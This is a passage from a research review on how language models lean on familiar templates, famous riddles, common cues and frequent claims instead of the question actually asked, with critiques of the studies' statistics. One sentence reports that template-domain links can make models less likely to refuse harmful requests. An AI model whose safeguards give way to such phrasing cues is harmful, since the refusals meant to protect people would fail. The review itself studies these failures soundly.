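Each version appeared in two conditions. In the in-domain condition, a question about a country used the country template. In the cross-domain condition, the question used a template for another kind of fact, such as genre: "Paris, in the most straightforward terms, evidently shares an established relationship with". The expected answer was still "France". A model that had learned to associate each template with one kind of fact should do worse in the cross-domain condition.

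These are the results for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already gone through post-training, with in-domain accuracy first and cross-domain accuracy second:

| Version | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
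| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy on exact, synonym and antonym prompts falls by roughly 40 to 50 points when the template comes from another domain. The base models show the same pattern, and the average drop on exact prompts across all six models is 51 points. Neither greater size nor post-training prevented the drop. The fine-tuning came after the post-training, so the experiment doesn't test whether post-training removes correlations that a model learned earlier.

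### How much does the structure contribute?

The antonym scores look like the strongest evidence that structure can override meaning, but they don't show that the models ignored the meaning if many of the antonym prompts reverse it twice. The models gave the expected answer about as often with antonyms as with synonyms, even though a sentence that denies a connection between Paris and something else gives no reason to answer "France". But in the country prompt, to "lack a detachment" is roughly to be connected, so "France" remains a sensible answer. Another antonym prompt that Shaib and colleagues print also reverses the meaning twice, beginning with "Common ignorance suggests" and continuing with "rarely connects to".

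The nonsense prompts better isolate the effect of sentence structure, because they keep the template but have no meaning. In-domain accuracy on them was 13% to 24%, so the famous answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. These scores do not support the claim in Zewe's MIT news article about the research, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that models "often" still gave the correct answer when the question was complete nonsense.

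In these models, sentence structure alone did not determine the answer. Accuracy on nonsense prompts was no higher with the right template than with the wrong one. This held at every model size, for both base and post-trained models. If the sequence of parts of speech could trigger the answer by itself, the country template should have produced more correct countries than the genre template.

Something besides structure must therefore explain the high scores on the synonym and antonym prompts. Vocabulary may contribute, because words like "association", "connection" and "detachment" tend to appear in similar contexts, so a model may treat them as related even when they are opposites. Small grammatical words may also contribute. The antonym version of the country prompt keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, whereas the nonsense version keeps only "to". The experiment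 can't separate the effects of these cues from the effect of the template, because the synonym and antonym prompts preserve both.

The paraphrases give some evidence that structure matters in combination with words. For in-domain prompts, the smallest model scored 91% on synonyms, which keep the structure, and 53% on paraphrases, which change it. The gap narrowed to 16 points for the middle model and 9 for the largest, so larger models handled a new structure better. But paraphrasing also moves the subject and adds words, so not all of the gap is due to the template.

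The largest model's cross-domain score supports the same conclusion. Its accuracy on paraphrases fell from 84% to 50% when they came from another domain, even though paraphrases do not follow the trained template. The model must have linked a kind of fact to at least some of each prompt's wording or meaning, not just to the order of its parts of speech. The smallest model's accuracy fell by only 9 points in the same comparison.

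The cross-domain answers may not be mistakes. The prompts are so vague that the template is often the only clue to which fact is wanted. Paris has a country, a continent and many other associations, and "shares an established relationship with" doesn't indicate which one to give. When a prompt about Catalonia used the template for "instance of", a relation that specifies what kind of thing something is, one model answered "province" where the scoring expected "Spain". Given what the model had learned, "province" was a reasonable answer. The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence patterns as cues, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow such a cue when the question is clearly about something else.

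The planted correlation was also unusually strong, with one template for each kind of fact and no exceptions. Ordinary training text is more varied, which is why Shaib and colleagues recommend a wider range of sentence structures within each domain.

### Testing finished models

Shaib and colleagues designed a test for this problem in finished models, where a developer can't choose the training data. They applied it to OLMo-2-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's open model Llama-4-Maverick. They used prompts from FlanV2, a training collection in which many different questions are inserted into a fixed set of templates. In one of its datasets, Sentiment140, the task is to label a Twitter post as positive, negative or neutral. In another, E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

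The test first asks each question with every exact template. If the model answers correctly with a template, that combination counts as in-domain, and if it answers wrongly, the combination counts as cross-domain. Questions that the model gets right with every template drop out. The researchers then rewrite the prompts in the other four versions and compare the scores with the patterns they would expect from different kinds of behaviour:

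| Behaviour | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the task | High, except on antonyms and nonsense | The same |
| Has memorised which answer goes with which input | High on every version | High on every version |
| Has memorised the exact prompts | High on exact prompts only | Not needed to identify it |
| Has linked particular words to a domain | High on exact prompts and synonyms, low on antonyms and nonsense | Low |
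| Has linked a template to a domain | High on synonyms, antonyms and nonsense | Much lower |

A model that has learned nothing useful would score low throughout. On synonym prompts, the results were:

| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

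OLMo-2-7B and the two GPT models all lost accuracy in the cross-domain condition. They also lost accuracy on two other FlanV2 datasets, where their scores on synonym prompts fell by 16 to 43 points. Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on links between templates and domains.

However, the way the test sorts its prompts would produce a drop even without such a link. The in-domain group contains only combinations the model has already got right, and the cross-domain group contains only those it has already got wrong. If a phrasing confuses the model, a version with synonyms will probably confuse it too, whatever the reason. The drop may therefore show only that the model's errors are consistent. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the templates before testing.

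The samples also seem to be very small. Shaib and colleagues don't report how many prompts each score is based on, but the percentages strongly suggest small numbers. Llama's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 were 33%, 67%, 83% and 50%, which are all sixths, and its cross-domain scores were all ninths. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit groups of 8 and 9 prompts, and GPT-4o's fit groups of 16 and 14. The groups could be multiples of these sizes, but then it would be a coincidence for so many scores to be such simple fractions.

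If the small counts are right, GPT-4o-mini fell from 8 correct out of 8 to 4 out of 9, and GPT-4o fell from 11 out of 16 to 5 out of 14. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as GPT-4o's about 14% of the time, and one at least as large as GPT-4o-mini's about 3% of the time. The sorting problem affects both results.

Some of the detailed scores don't match the expected pattern either. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets, so its results should be the most informative. On Sentiment140, it scored 85% on in-domain synonyms but 46% on antonyms and 15% on nonsense. By the researchers' own classification, that looks more like a link between words and domain than between template and domain. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 89% on both antonyms and nonsense but only 44% on synonyms, although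 a model that relied on templates should do well on all three.

Llama-4-Maverick's E-SNLI scores barely changed between conditions, at 84% and 81% on synonyms and 60% and 56% on nonsense. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised which answers go with which inputs. It may instead have identified the task from the rest of the prompt. The sample antonym prompts they print for Sentiment140 still contain the post and the three possible labels, so a model could infer that the task is the usual classification. One includes the question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", and GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive. It could have given that answer by ignoring the "not", without relying on any template.

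Shaib and colleagues also found that links between templates and domains can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

They describe their GPT-4o and Llama results as speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Without that information, they could not tell whether a template was tied to a domain in the model's training text. They also did not test any reasoning models, so it is unclear whether working through a question before answering would make a model rely less on templates.

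## Why do models answer the familiar version of an altered question?

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is the next day. A model trained on many copies of the original may still answer that the horse is named Sunday.

Shaib and colleagues had to create their own link between wording and answer. A famous riddle already has one because nearly all of its copies online give the same answer.

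### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. This gave them 30 matched pairs, in which the two items differ only in the feature under study. In one original riddle, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the other end of the rope is loose. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post, but the food is only 3 metres away.

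They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses, and asked each of 100 people six of the questions. These are the results from June 2026, with four of the nine models shown separately:

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
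| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, whereas people did better. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick, such as a pun or a hidden meaning. The altered riddles allow a fairer comparison of reasoning. Scores on the genuine riddles are a poor guide because the models' training data probably included the answers, while the researchers excluded people's responses to riddles they already knew.

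Given the same wording, people treated only 11.6% of the altered riddles as trick questions, compared with 49.7% for the models. It is odd to ask "How is this possible?" about something ordinary, so a model could reasonably treat it as a trick question. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be a rational guess for a system trained on riddles, but they criticize the models for not checking whether the particular question contains a trick.

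A few of the errors are debatable. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the only accepted answer is that there are four people. But three people could also take one fish each and leave one over. Still, each riddle is worth only about three percentage points, so a few debatable riddles can't explain a 34-point gap.

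### Recall of the original

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

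The researchers then compared recall with accuracy. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model that otherwise had an even chance on both, that means 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

This is better evidence for frequency bias than the drop in accuracy alone, because knowing a riddle well should otherwise do no harm. It is still a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. For example, removing the trick from a famous riddle may leave a vaguer question. The altered echo riddle describes something that has a mouth, ears and a body and feels the wind, and the expected answer is "a person".

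Good recall doesn't always lead to the wrong answer either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, yet Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered versions. This fits the 99-to-1 example in the first section, where a strong prior causes a mistake only if the altered word gets too little weight.

### Altered puzzles and reasoning models

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models reasoned step by step before answering, so the scores reflect quick answers. They switched reasoning off for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. Their prompt also asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work through the question.

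In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had already tried altered puzzles on models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit.

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour groups by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two groups must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is easy, because the purple and yellow ones can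 pair off and all turn maroon.

The models did well on the original puzzles but tended to fail on the easy versions, often by reusing steps from the harder solution. To check whether the models could handle the easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the easy puzzles that still resembled famous ones, so the familiar wording caused at least part of the problem.

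*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same pattern in eleven models tested on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, sometimes reproducing a memorised solution that no longer applied.

### Facts that models know but don't use

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues measured how much reasoning helps by running the same model with less and more of it on TrapQA, which has two sets of questions. The larger set contains the questions about pairs of scientists discussed in the first section. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the missing Nobel Prize rules out Einstein.

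The table gives error rates for all the questions and for those where the model knew both relevant facts when asked separately, such as whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did:

| Model | All questions, less reasoning | All questions, more reasoning | Both facts known, less reasoning | Both facts known, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 34.5% | 6.0% |
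| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

More reasoning removed almost three quarters of the errors for DeepSeek and Claude, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and didn't help Gemini. As with o1 on ciphers, some errors remained. Gemini's rates may be low partly because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions. The two columns on the right include some lucky guesses, since a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

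When a model got only one of the two facts right, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist. This was true in all eight model settings, even though either fact is enough to settle a choice between two people. This suggests that the models often reached the right answer by rejecting a tempting wrong one.

Hu and colleagues developed the second set, 500 everyday choices, from common word associations. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Error rates were 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not compare amounts of reasoning on this set.

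These questions need little specialist knowledge, so the errors are unlikely to come from missing facts. But some of the expected answers are matters of convention. In one item, the user wants to tell a projection operator, who is busy with a live show, where to find a spare cable. The expected answer is to send a chat message rather than walk over.

Newer models also fail to apply things they know. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, but it identified the problem and declined only 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already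 made a model fail.

The models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the task. Even with the task, the model GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still went along with the request in 44.0% of cases.

### The car wash question as a contest between cues

The car wash question from the first section is a simple example of the same failure. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a social media post from February 2026, in which four chat assistants all recommended walking.

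Four days later, Wunderlich (2026) published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for the software company Opper. Only five of the 53 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommended driving in all ten trials, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two options, 71.5% chose driving. One question in a company's blog post is limited evidence, but it suggests that many people also get the question wrong when they answer quickly.

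The argument behind Hu and colleagues' theorem, applied to the car wash, has four steps:

1. The prompt contains a distance, 50 metres, and a purpose, washing the car. Each cue suggests a task. The distance suggests choosing the easiest way to travel, and the purpose suggests getting the car to the car wash.
2. Each pairing of a cue with a task has a prior, written π, which depends on how often the pairing occurred in pretraining. Hu and colleagues assume that the distance pairing is more common.
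3. The rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two cues or their tasks, so the priors decide how much weight each pairing gets.
4. Each pairing leads to a different answer, and the model is at least as sure of "walk" given the distance as it is of "drive" given the purpose.

The theorem then compares the two answers:

P(walk | prompt) / P(drive | prompt) ≳ [π(distance) / π(purpose)] × [P(walk | distance) / P(drive | purpose)] ≳ 1

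Both fractions in the middle are at least 1, so the odds favour walking. If the distance pairing is 30 times as common and the model is equally confident in each answer, the odds are 30 to 1.

This conclusion comes almost entirely from step 3, the strong assumption from the first section. A smaller weakness in the proof is that Hu and colleagues leave out one factor because it is bounded. A bounded factor can still be well below 1, which could reverse the result.

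Their weaker version replaces step 3 with a limit. The prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each pairing by up to some factor B, so it can change the odds by a factor of at most B². The common pairing is sure to win only if its advantage is greater than that. With odds of 30 to 1, walking still wins if B is 5, because the prompt can change the odds by a factor of at most 25. If B is 6, the prompt could change them by a factor of 36, which is enough to favour driving.

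### How far does the prompt shift the balance?

Li and colleagues measured the shift in seven open models. They asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then did the same for a coffee shop, where the right answer really does depend on the distance. The table converts their scores for four of the models into odds:

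| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m, odds of walking | Car wash at 10 m, odds of walking | First favours driving for coffee | First favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 980,000 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 | 134 to 1 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 to 1 | 15 to 1 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 500 m | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip affects the answer but does not settle it. In each of the seven models, the car wash curve has about the same shape as the coffee curve but is lower by a roughly constant amount. On average, asking about the car wash instead of coffee divides the odds that the model recommends walking by about 7 in GPT-OSS-20B and by about 24,000 in Qwen3-4B. The answer still depends on distance in six of the seven models, which recommend walking when the car wash is near and driving only when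 it is far away.

Step 3 fits these results poorly. At 3 kilometres, GPT-OSS-20B favours walking for coffee but driving to the car wash, so the purpose outweighs the distance. At 10 metres, the distance outweighs the purpose by 15 to 1. Fixed weights for the two cues can't easily produce both results. Hu and colleagues could reply that each distance is a separate cue with its own prior, but their theory would then fit almost any curve.

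The weaker version, in which the prompt shifts the odds by a limited amount, fits much better. GPT-OSS-20B comes close to the example in the first section, where the odds were 99 to 1 and the evidence was too weak to overturn them. GPT-OSS-120B reaches the right answer with a shift of similar size because its initial preference for walking is only weak.

Li and colleagues also wrote three versions of each of 19 everyday scenarios, with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one, as expected if cues compete.

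These results don't show that word frequency caused the preference for walking. Li and colleagues didn't count anything in the training text, and walking 10 metres for coffee is sensible advice that a model could also have learned in post-training. Their curves show the seven models' probabilities immediately after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning. The coffee and car wash prompts also differ in more than the need to bring a car.

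Instructions can also affect which version of the question a model answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, it never recommended driving. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it recommended driving 85% of the time. Giving it facts about the user's car instead, including where it was parked, raised the rate only to 30%. Jo suggests that the instruction worked because it made the model state the goal before reaching a conclusion.

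Other text in the prompt can undo this gain. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same kind of instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, the scores were 0 and 6 out of 20. Both experiments used only one question, but their results are hard to explain if the balance depends on pretraining frequency alone.

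### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also recommend driving without considering that the car must be there. In Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking pollutes more.

To detect such cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 matched pairs in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. They tested ten models in July 2026 with default reasoning settings. The last column covers only the questions that resemble the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination:

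| | Meets the requirement when it applies | Acts as if it applies when it doesn't | Meets the requirement, car-wash type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 28% |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | – |

A test that contained only the first kind of question would rank Claude Opus 4.6 above every other model. But in almost a fifth of its answers to the other kind, it chose the more cautious action when nothing required it. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. (The human figures are somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the questions.)

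The over-cautious answers complicate the idea that a common cue, such as a short distance, simply overrides an unstated requirement. The models may have a learned prior in favour of the cautious option, or they may have learned the trick question's usual answer after it became famous. "Drive" was the well-known answer to the car wash question after February 2026, so a model trained on later text might recommend driving even to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues accept that exposure to the famous question may have raised some scores, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

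The car-wash type of requirement remains hard for some models. GPT-5.4 met every other type in all its answers but met this one less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always met the car-wash requirement.

### Altered arithmetic problems

An earlier result suggested that models depend on familiar wording even in simple arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models in 2024, and accuracy generally fell on the new versions, although for many models the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell much further when they added a supposedly irrelevant detail. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

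A re-run in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant details, so the re-run used 945 new problems, with details written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024, but many of the details were arguably relevant. In one problem about basketball scores, the detail was that a review had changed three of a player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which would alter the total.

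GPT-5.5 then judged which details were truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On these, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A less strict judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the problems, with the same result. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from models reasonably using details that the test counted as irrelevant.

The filter may also have made the test easier. A detail that could mislead one model is more likely to look relevant to another, so removing the doubtful problems probably removed some of the most effective distractions. The small remaining drop is good evidence that these models can ignore a clearly irrelevant detail, but weaker evidence that they can ignore a subtle one.

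The arithmetic problems also differ from the riddles because changing a name or number in an ordinary problem doesn't usually evoke a different, famous answer, whereas the cowboy riddle evokes a specific wrong one. Still, the re-run is a reason to check that an altered question has a single clear answer. Most of the altered riddles probably do, since people scored 80.5% on them. Li and colleagues applied a stricter check, keeping a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action, and GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the car-wash type.

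## Do models confuse what is often said with what is true?

Familiar claims, like familiar questions, can mislead a model. "Google owns YouTube" is true, but it doesn't follow from every sentence about the two companies. A model may still accept it as a conclusion because the claim is so common in the training text.

Researchers test for this with the same inference task as HANS, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "Apple bought Samsung" implies "Apple owns Samsung", although both are false. "Google owns YouTube" doesn't imply "Google bought YouTube", although both are true, because a company can own something it built itself.

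### Accepting a conclusion because it is familiar

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for two biases in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all now long outdated. One was attestation bias, the tendency to accept a hypothesis because it appears in the training text, whatever the premise. They couldn't search the training text, so they asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and used the answer as a sign of whether the claim had appeared there.

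When a model accepts a familiar hypothesis, it may be right because the premise supports it. McKenna and colleagues therefore replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The hypothesis stays the same, so it is just as familiar, but every "yes" should now be an error.

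The second column of the table shows how much more often each model made this error when it had judged the hypothesis familiar. The other columns give scores on the original pairs, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Wrong "yes", familiar compared with unfamiliar | Score when familiarity points to the right answer | Score when it points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times as likely | 65.5 | 8.1 |
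| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times as likely | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times as likely | 79.1 | 31.5 |

When McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand, 9.6% still implied the hypothesis by accident. Some of these cases may have inflated the ratios, since a vague hypothesis is both easier to imply and more likely to be true.

In another test, they kept the verbs and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice", which implies "India exports rice", became a sentence about Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith apples. The inference is just as valid, but GPT-3.5 recognised only 66.5% of the valid inferences with random obscure names and 55.3% with random famous ones, compared with 92.3% with the original names. The other two models also did worse with famous names than with obscure ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to look up memorised statements. It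 is also possible that the models rejected the new claims about famous places because they were false, even though they followed from the premises.

In both explanations, a model uses outside knowledge when it should use only the premise. But the experiments don't show that the frequency of a claim caused the error, because they measured familiarity by what the model believed, not by how often the claim appeared in training text.

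The bias seems to start in pretraining. The base models LLaMA and PaLM already had it, and GPT-3.5 still had it after post-training. Instructing the models to ignore information from their training data made little difference.

### Accepting a conclusion because its verb is common

The other bias, relative frequency bias, is the tendency to accept a hypothesis when its verb is more common than the premise's verb. McKenna and colleagues estimated verb frequencies from Google's digitised books and left out the third of pairs whose verbs were about equally common. They also replaced names with labels such as "location X" and "food Y" so the models couldn't recall facts about them. With random premises, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "yes" when the hypothesis had the more common verb.

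This habit often gives the right answer, because a specific statement implies a more general one and general words tend to be more common. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) checked this with WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. The general verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the specific ones.

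The table applies the rule "say yes if the hypothesis has the more common verb" to four simple examples:

| Premise → hypothesis | More common verb | Answer under the rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana whispered to Ben → Ana talked to Ben | talked | Yes | Yes |
| Ana talked to Ben → Ana whispered to Ben | talked | No | No |
| The team forfeited the match → The team won the match | won | Yes | No |
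| Ana killed the wasp → Ana harmed the wasp | killed | No | Yes |

The rule works for whispering and talking because talking is both more general and more common. It fails for the match because "won" is common but isn't a more general word for "forfeited". It fails for the wasp because killing is a kind of harm, but people write about killing more often than about harming.

Common verbs also tend to be more general, which complicates the random-premise results. More premises imply a general hypothesis, so a random premise probably happened to imply the hypothesis more often when the hypothesis had a common verb. Some of the extra "yes" answers may therefore have been correct.

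### Fine-tuning on inference data

A model can also pick up this rule from the datasets that developers use to teach inference. In four of them, Cheng and colleagues found that the hypothesis's verbs are on average more common than the premise's when the hypothesis follows, and less common when it doesn't. But the size of the difference varies greatly. In valid pairs, the hypothesis verbs are almost six times as frequent as the premise verbs in the Entailment Graphs dataset, but only 5% more frequent in MNLI.

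They then fine-tuned four models on Entailment Graphs, which consists of valid inferences about things that aren't true, and tested them on a different dataset. The scores measure how well a model separates valid pairs from invalid ones, with 100 as a perfect score. "With the rule" means that the frequency rule gives the right answer, and "against" means that it gives the wrong one:

| Model | Before, with the rule | Before, against | After, with the rule | After, against |
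|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse on pairs that go against the rule than on pairs that fit it, and fine-tuning widened the gap. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to rely more on frequency. But the gap widened mainly because scores rose on pairs that fit the rule. Scores on pairs that go against it barely changed, though they should have fallen if the models had only come to follow the rule more closely. Fine-tuning may have made the models both better at inference and more biased, with the two effects cancelling out on pairs that go against the rule.

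The comparison also can't separate frequency from meaning. Pairs that fit the rule usually go from specific to general, so a model could do well on them because it has learned that specific statements imply general ones. Separating the two would take matched pairs in which the verbs are equally general but differ in frequency.

### Logic and belief in newer models

People also tend to accept bad arguments when they agree with the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several earlier studies that found the same tendency in language models.

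By late 2025, the strongest models had almost lost the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, all things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100% of the time when logic and belief pointed to the same answer and 98.6% when they conflicted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% and 53.6%.

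The gap for weaker models is misleading, though. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense conclusions with unbelievable ones. As a result, most of the arguments in the "conflict" group are valid, and most of those in the "agree" group are invalid. From the totals they report, a model that called every argument invalid would score 78% when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict, without using any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, with scores of 82% and 35%, but it accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so its gap comes mostly from its tendency to call arguments invalid.

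### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

In the inference task, the premise contains all the information a model needs. For factual questions, the model has to recall the answer, and it may give a well-known name instead of the correct one.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) examined this in six models, using questions about films, songs and basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. Between about 40% and 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) were more popular than the right answer, depending on the subject. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong answer would be more popular. The median number of language editions is more informative:

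| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 75 | 186 |

ChatGPT replaced obscure birthplaces with famous cities, but its wrong film directors were usually less famous than the right ones. It kept naming the same cities, and only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. But a big city is a sensible guess when you don't know where somebody was born, so the birthplace errors aren't clear evidence of a frequency bias.

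Models' confidence in their wrong answers is better evidence that they treat common associations as true. When ChatGPT gave a wrong answer about a film or song, it tended to assign that answer a higher probability if more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the answer and the film or song. After controlling for the popularity of the answer and of the film or song, Ni and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The pattern was weaker in the five open models. For birthplaces, ChatGPT's correlation was close to zero, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a city.

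### Removing a preference for common tokens

These correlations can't show whether frequency caused the errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this more directly by removing a frequency-related signal from inside a model and checking whether the right answer appeared.

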